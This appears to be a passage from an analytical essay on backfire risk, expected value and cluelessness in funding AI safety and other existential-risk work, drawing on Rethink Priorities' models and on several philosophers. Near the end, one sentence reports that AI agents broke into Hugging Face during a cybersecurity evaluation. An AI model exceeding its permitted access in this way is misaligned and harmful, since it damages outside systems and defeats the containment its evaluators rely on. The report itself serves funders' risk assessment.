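If a project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of backfiring, the backfire can be up to 2.33 times as large as the success before the project does more harm than good on average. If the funder gives harms five times as much weight as benefits, the limit falls to 0.47 times. With the default harm and no extra weight, the chance of backfire could rise from 30% to 77% before the expected effect became negative.

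The 97.3% affects the size of the expected effect but not whether it is positive, so it does not appear in the break-even formula. When Rethink Priorities published the model, some commenters thought that such an expensive project should have a better chance of success. A team member replied that alignment might be too hard for money to solve, or easy enough to solve without it, and that getting companies to use a solution could also be difficult. Another commenter thought a larger project should have a higher chance of both success and backfire, which the team found reasonable. Staff also told users to put very little trust in the default values. The calculation is therefore useful as a method, but not as evidence that AI safety work has 70-to-30 odds of doing good.

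In another of Clatterbuck's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the expected effect is 2% of the benefit, almost twice the 1.08% in the table. But the expected effect falls to zero when the harm is only 1.22 times the benefit. A funder who compares only expected effects would choose this project, although a much smaller error could make it harmful.

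She also argues that backfire matters most for projects with modest benefits. If harm and benefit grow in proportion, a project's size alone cannot change whether it does more good than harm. But if possible backfires halve a project's value, one that promises an enormous reduction in risk may still be better than malaria nets, while one that promises a modest reduction may not.

### Why the 2023 average changed sign

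The default settings help explain why the 2023 model's average changed sign between runs of 150,000 draws when it allowed for a long future. With these settings, the large AI project affects the risk in an average of 4,050 draws per run, lowering it in 2,835 and raising it in 1,215. In most of these draws, the project doesn't change the outcome. One user who ran it with the default settings found that it changed the outcome in fewer than 0.4% of draws, which would be at most about 600 per run.

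When the model allows humanity to settle space, one of those 600 draws might contain a trillion times as many lives as all the others combined. The average then has the same sign as that draw. If each draw involved a similar number of lives, the average would be fairly stable.

With the default settings, each backfire is 30% as likely to cause an extinction as each success is to prevent one. Overall, the project causes nine extinctions for every 70 it prevents. If one draw dominates the average, it has a 9-in-79 chance of being harmful, so about one run in nine would have a negative average. If the harm were as large as the benefit, three runs in ten would.

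With billions of draws, futures of every size come up many times. Good outcomes outnumber bad ones by almost eight to one at each size, and the average settles on a positive number. The extra draws remove the noise, but they don't make the 70-to-30 odds more accurate.

### When backfires and large futures go together

The eight-to-one advantage also depends on the model sampling the chance of backfire independently of the size of the future. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would settle space quickly, the projects' expected value could be massively negative.

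Suppose that 99% of possible futures are small, with one unit of value at stake in each, and 1% are vast, with a million units at stake. A project has a 70% chance of gaining the value at stake and a 30% chance of losing the same amount, whether the future is small or vast. Its expected value is about 4,000 units, nearly all of it from the vast futures.

Now suppose the chance of backfire is 60% in the vast futures and 29.7% in the small ones. The overall chance is still 30%, but the expected value is about −2,000 units. An evaluator could follow thousands of such projects, confirm that 70% did good, and still be wrong about the sign of the total.

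Such a connection is plausible because the AI progress that would let people settle space quickly might also leave safety researchers the least time to notice mistakes. But backfire could also be less likely in vast futures, if a civilisation able to build one were better at correcting bad policies. Rethink Priorities knew of no connection that it had left out, and thought treating the inputs as independent might be the best anyone could do. With the default harm, the chance of backfire in the vast futures would have to exceed 77% to reverse the sign, so a weak connection would not be enough.

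### Why the AI fund's score became negative

The Cross-Cause Fund's model contains a similar reversal. In the published walkthrough, which uses March 2026 data, Longview's AI fund scores +1.10 × 10^30 under a worldview that values humans and is neutral about risk. When Rethink Priorities applies the upside-sceptical profile, which discounts extreme benefits, the score falls to −2.71 × 10^31, about 25 times as far from zero.

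The same thing happens with an invented project that has a 1% chance of producing 1,000 units of good and a 0.96% chance of producing 1,000 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. Its average is +0.4 units. The profile gives almost no weight to the top 1% of outcomes, which contains all the good ones, but still counts the harmful ones in full. The score falls to −9.8, which is also about 25 times as far from zero as the average.

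Discounting benefits cannot create harm, so the AI fund's neutral score must already have included the harm. Reversing the calculation gives a total harm of at least 2.65 × 10^31. The benefits were at most about 4% larger than the harms, so a 5% increase in the harms would have made even the neutral score negative. For Sentinel Bio, the same calculation shows that the benefits could be up to 23 times as large as the harms. With the 2023 defaults for the large AI project, the benefits were almost eight times as large as the harms.

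The AI fund's neutral score in the March data was therefore positive by a very narrow margin. This matters more than the reversal because it doesn't depend on the donor's attitude to extreme benefits. Rethink Priorities has changed its method since March, so the numbers don't describe its current view of the fund.

The walkthrough says the score is negative because the most likely outcome in the model is slightly harmful. In the invented project, however, the most likely outcome is no effect. A negative score doesn't have to mean that the fund will probably do harm.

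The upside-sceptical profile discounts benefits but not harms, yet a donor who distrusts extreme simulations has as much reason to distrust the worst as the best. If the rule discounted both ends equally, the invented project would score almost exactly zero. Discounting only benefits suits a donor who wants to be cautious better than one who thinks the model exaggerates.

The way the model handles diminishing returns could also hide harm, because it doesn't distinguish between projects that become less likely to succeed as they grow and projects that become more likely to backfire. If an AI policy fund ran out of experienced groups to fund and started paying amateurs who annoyed officials, its last million dollars could do harm, but the model could only score that money as worth little or nothing.

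### Known odds and cluelessness

If a bag holds 70 green balls and 30 red ones, you can check that the chance of drawing a green one is 70% by counting the balls. A 70% chance that an AI grant will do good is somebody's best guess, because nobody can count how many past AI grants reduced existential risk and how many increased it. Cluelessness is the view that any such guess about a grant's overall effect is arbitrary.

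The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, an action could have huge consequences, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be good or bad. For example, a grant might delay someone's journey home, which changes whom they meet and eventually who is born. A funder can treat such possibilities as cancelling out. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect benefit and specific reasons to expect harm, with no clear way to weigh them. Training AI safety researchers is an example, because some may prevent a disaster while others help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

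Andreas Mogensen, also a philosopher, has examined what follows if people respond to this uncertainty with a range of probabilities. Suppose a project's possible harm and benefit are the same size, and the evidence is compatible with any chance of a good effect between 40% and 80%. If the project has an effect, its expected value lies between −20% and +60% of the benefit. Under a permissive rule called maximality, a choice is acceptable unless another choice is better at every probability in the range. Funding the project is better at 80% and rejecting it is better at 40%, so both are acceptable. Mogensen argues that once distant effects count, it may likewise be acceptable to fund either malaria nets or wishes for sick children.

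Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 work adds the problem of unawareness, which is that people can't give sensible probabilities to outcomes they haven't thought of or can describe only vaguely. DiGiovanni sees no reason to assume that the effects of these outcomes cancel out. MIRI's first donors, for example, could hardly have considered the chance that its founder would turn against its original purpose and later introduce an AI company to that company's first investor.

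Defenders of expected value reply that a funder has to decide anyway. Averaging the range from 40% to 80% gives 60%, so if the project has an effect, its expected value is a fifth of the benefit. Someone who accepts cluelessness can answer that the midpoint is as arbitrary as either end, and that a funder can decide for other reasons.

Another reply is that cluelessness applies to malaria nets too. Nets affect population, economic growth and politics, and through them the risk of extinction. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, who had been giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, didn't know whether GiveWell's top charities raise or lower that risk. If unknown distant effects are a reason to reject AI safety work, they are equally a reason to doubt that nets do good overall. A donor could consistently ignore distant effects for every cause and compare only the near ones. That would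 favour nets, but the donor would not be aiming to do the most good over the whole future.

The value of preventing extinction can have an uncertain sign too. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* argues that preventing extinction could be bad in expectation, and that its value depends on how humanity would otherwise go extinct. Clatterbuck points out that the worst outcome might be survival in a terrible state, such as a miserable dictatorship run by AI or a world with even more factory farming. Someone who takes this seriously may prefer work that improves the future to work that only makes human survival more likely.

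The Cross-Cause Fund's model now has separate factors for cluelessness and for effects that fade. A donor can therefore set the cluelessness factor to 1 for the next 20 years and to 0 for later centuries.

Only a factor of zero represents cluelessness. A factor of 0.1 shrinks the estimated effect to a tenth but keeps its sign, even though a clueless donor doubts the sign. As with Sentinel Bio's score, any factor much above zero also leaves the distant future dominant, so a very doubtful donor gets nearly the same ranking as one with no doubts.

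### What a funder can do

The simplest response is to fund anything whose expected value clears the funding bar. This is reasonable if the estimate is unbiased and the funder makes many decisions of similar size. It becomes dangerous when any one of several funders can start a project alone. If each of ten funders independently has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Funders can reduce it by asking why others said no. This is especially important in a system like the S-process, where an applicant needs only one enthusiastic supporter.

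Spreading money over several projects lowers the chance that the portfolio does harm overall. If every project has a 30% chance of backfiring and all the effects are the same size, the chance of overall harm is 30% with one project, 16% with five independent projects and 8% with 11. The expected value per dollar stays the same. But whether AI projects help or harm often depends on the same question, such as whether helping cautious companies stay ahead lowers the risk. If the answer makes all 11 projects good or all of them bad, the chance of overall harm is still 30%. Adding a biosecurity or global health grant protects against overall harm better than adding another AI grant based on the same assumption.

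A funder can also prefer projects that are unlikely to backfire. In biosecurity, Clatterbuck suggests air filters and protective equipment, since they help against ordinary diseases and it is hard to see how they would make a pandemic more likely. She considers searching for dangerous viruses much riskier, because the findings could reach someone who wants to use them. For AI, she tentatively rates governance and evaluations as fairly safe and a pause as somewhat riskier, because less careful developers might get ahead. She is most worried about developing new kinds of AI agents.

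She presents these rankings as speculative, and events since 2024 have made one of them look less certain. METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a cybersecurity evaluation. Evaluations can still be worth their risks, but a funder should ask how the tester will contain the models before assuming that an evaluation is safe.

Choosing robust projects can mean giving up expected benefit. Suppose an AI project has a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, while an air-filter project has a 95% chance of doing 50 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 50 units of harm. For a funder who weighs good and harm equally, the AI project is worth 40 units on average and the filters 45. If the funder gives harm five times as much weight as good, the AI project falls to −80, but the filters are still worth 35. If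 the AI project could instead do 200 units of good, it would be worth 110 to the funder who weighs good and harm equally, and choosing the filters would mean giving up more than half the expected benefit.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares a risky existential-risk project with a more conservative one. Even slight aversion to wasting money or doing harm makes the risky project worse than doing nothing. The conservative project remains worthwhile at low levels of aversion, but not at moderate ones. A donor might give up saving ten people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. Under one of the report's rules, that donor should support neither project. A donor who maximises expected value would accept a chance of just over 1%. In an informal Twitter poll by Laura Duffy, who wrote the report, about a third of the risk-averse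 respondents wanted a chance of more than 5%.

That result counts against existential-risk work in general, because even a very safe project usually prevents nothing. Donors who mainly want to avoid causing harm can reject the risky project without penalising the conservative one for probably having no effect. The two attitudes lead to different portfolios, so a funder should decide which it holds before choosing a rule.

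A funder might instead pay for a study of whether a project would help or do harm. Suppose that, after subtracting its cost, the project has a 70% chance of doing $20 million of good and a 30% chance of doing $20 million of harm. Funding it now is worth $8 million on average. If the study could reveal the sign with certainty, the funder would pay for the project only if it would help, which is worth $14 million on average. The value of information is the difference, so the study is worth up to $6 million.

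A less reliable study is worth much less. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad, following it is worth $10 million on average, so the funder should pay at most $2 million for the study. If it is right 70% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the project would still have an even chance of being good after an unfavourable result and the funder would have no reason to reject it.

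Some questions about the sign are easier to study than others. Training programmes can record how many graduates take jobs making AI more capable and ask employers who else they would have hired. Campaigners can test messages on small groups and interview officials before running a large campaign. Technical researchers can ask developers whether a safety method also helped them release a product sooner. These answers cover only part of the causal chain, but they could rule out some of the ways a project might do harm.

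An organisation can also stop work that might be doing harm. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes because it was seriously unsure whether the programme had done good or harm, given its opportunities to accelerate AI. That was a reasonable choice if Lightcone had better uses for the money and staff. But it is also uncertain whether closing a programme does good or harm, and a funder that stops whenever it has doubts will also end some of its best projects.
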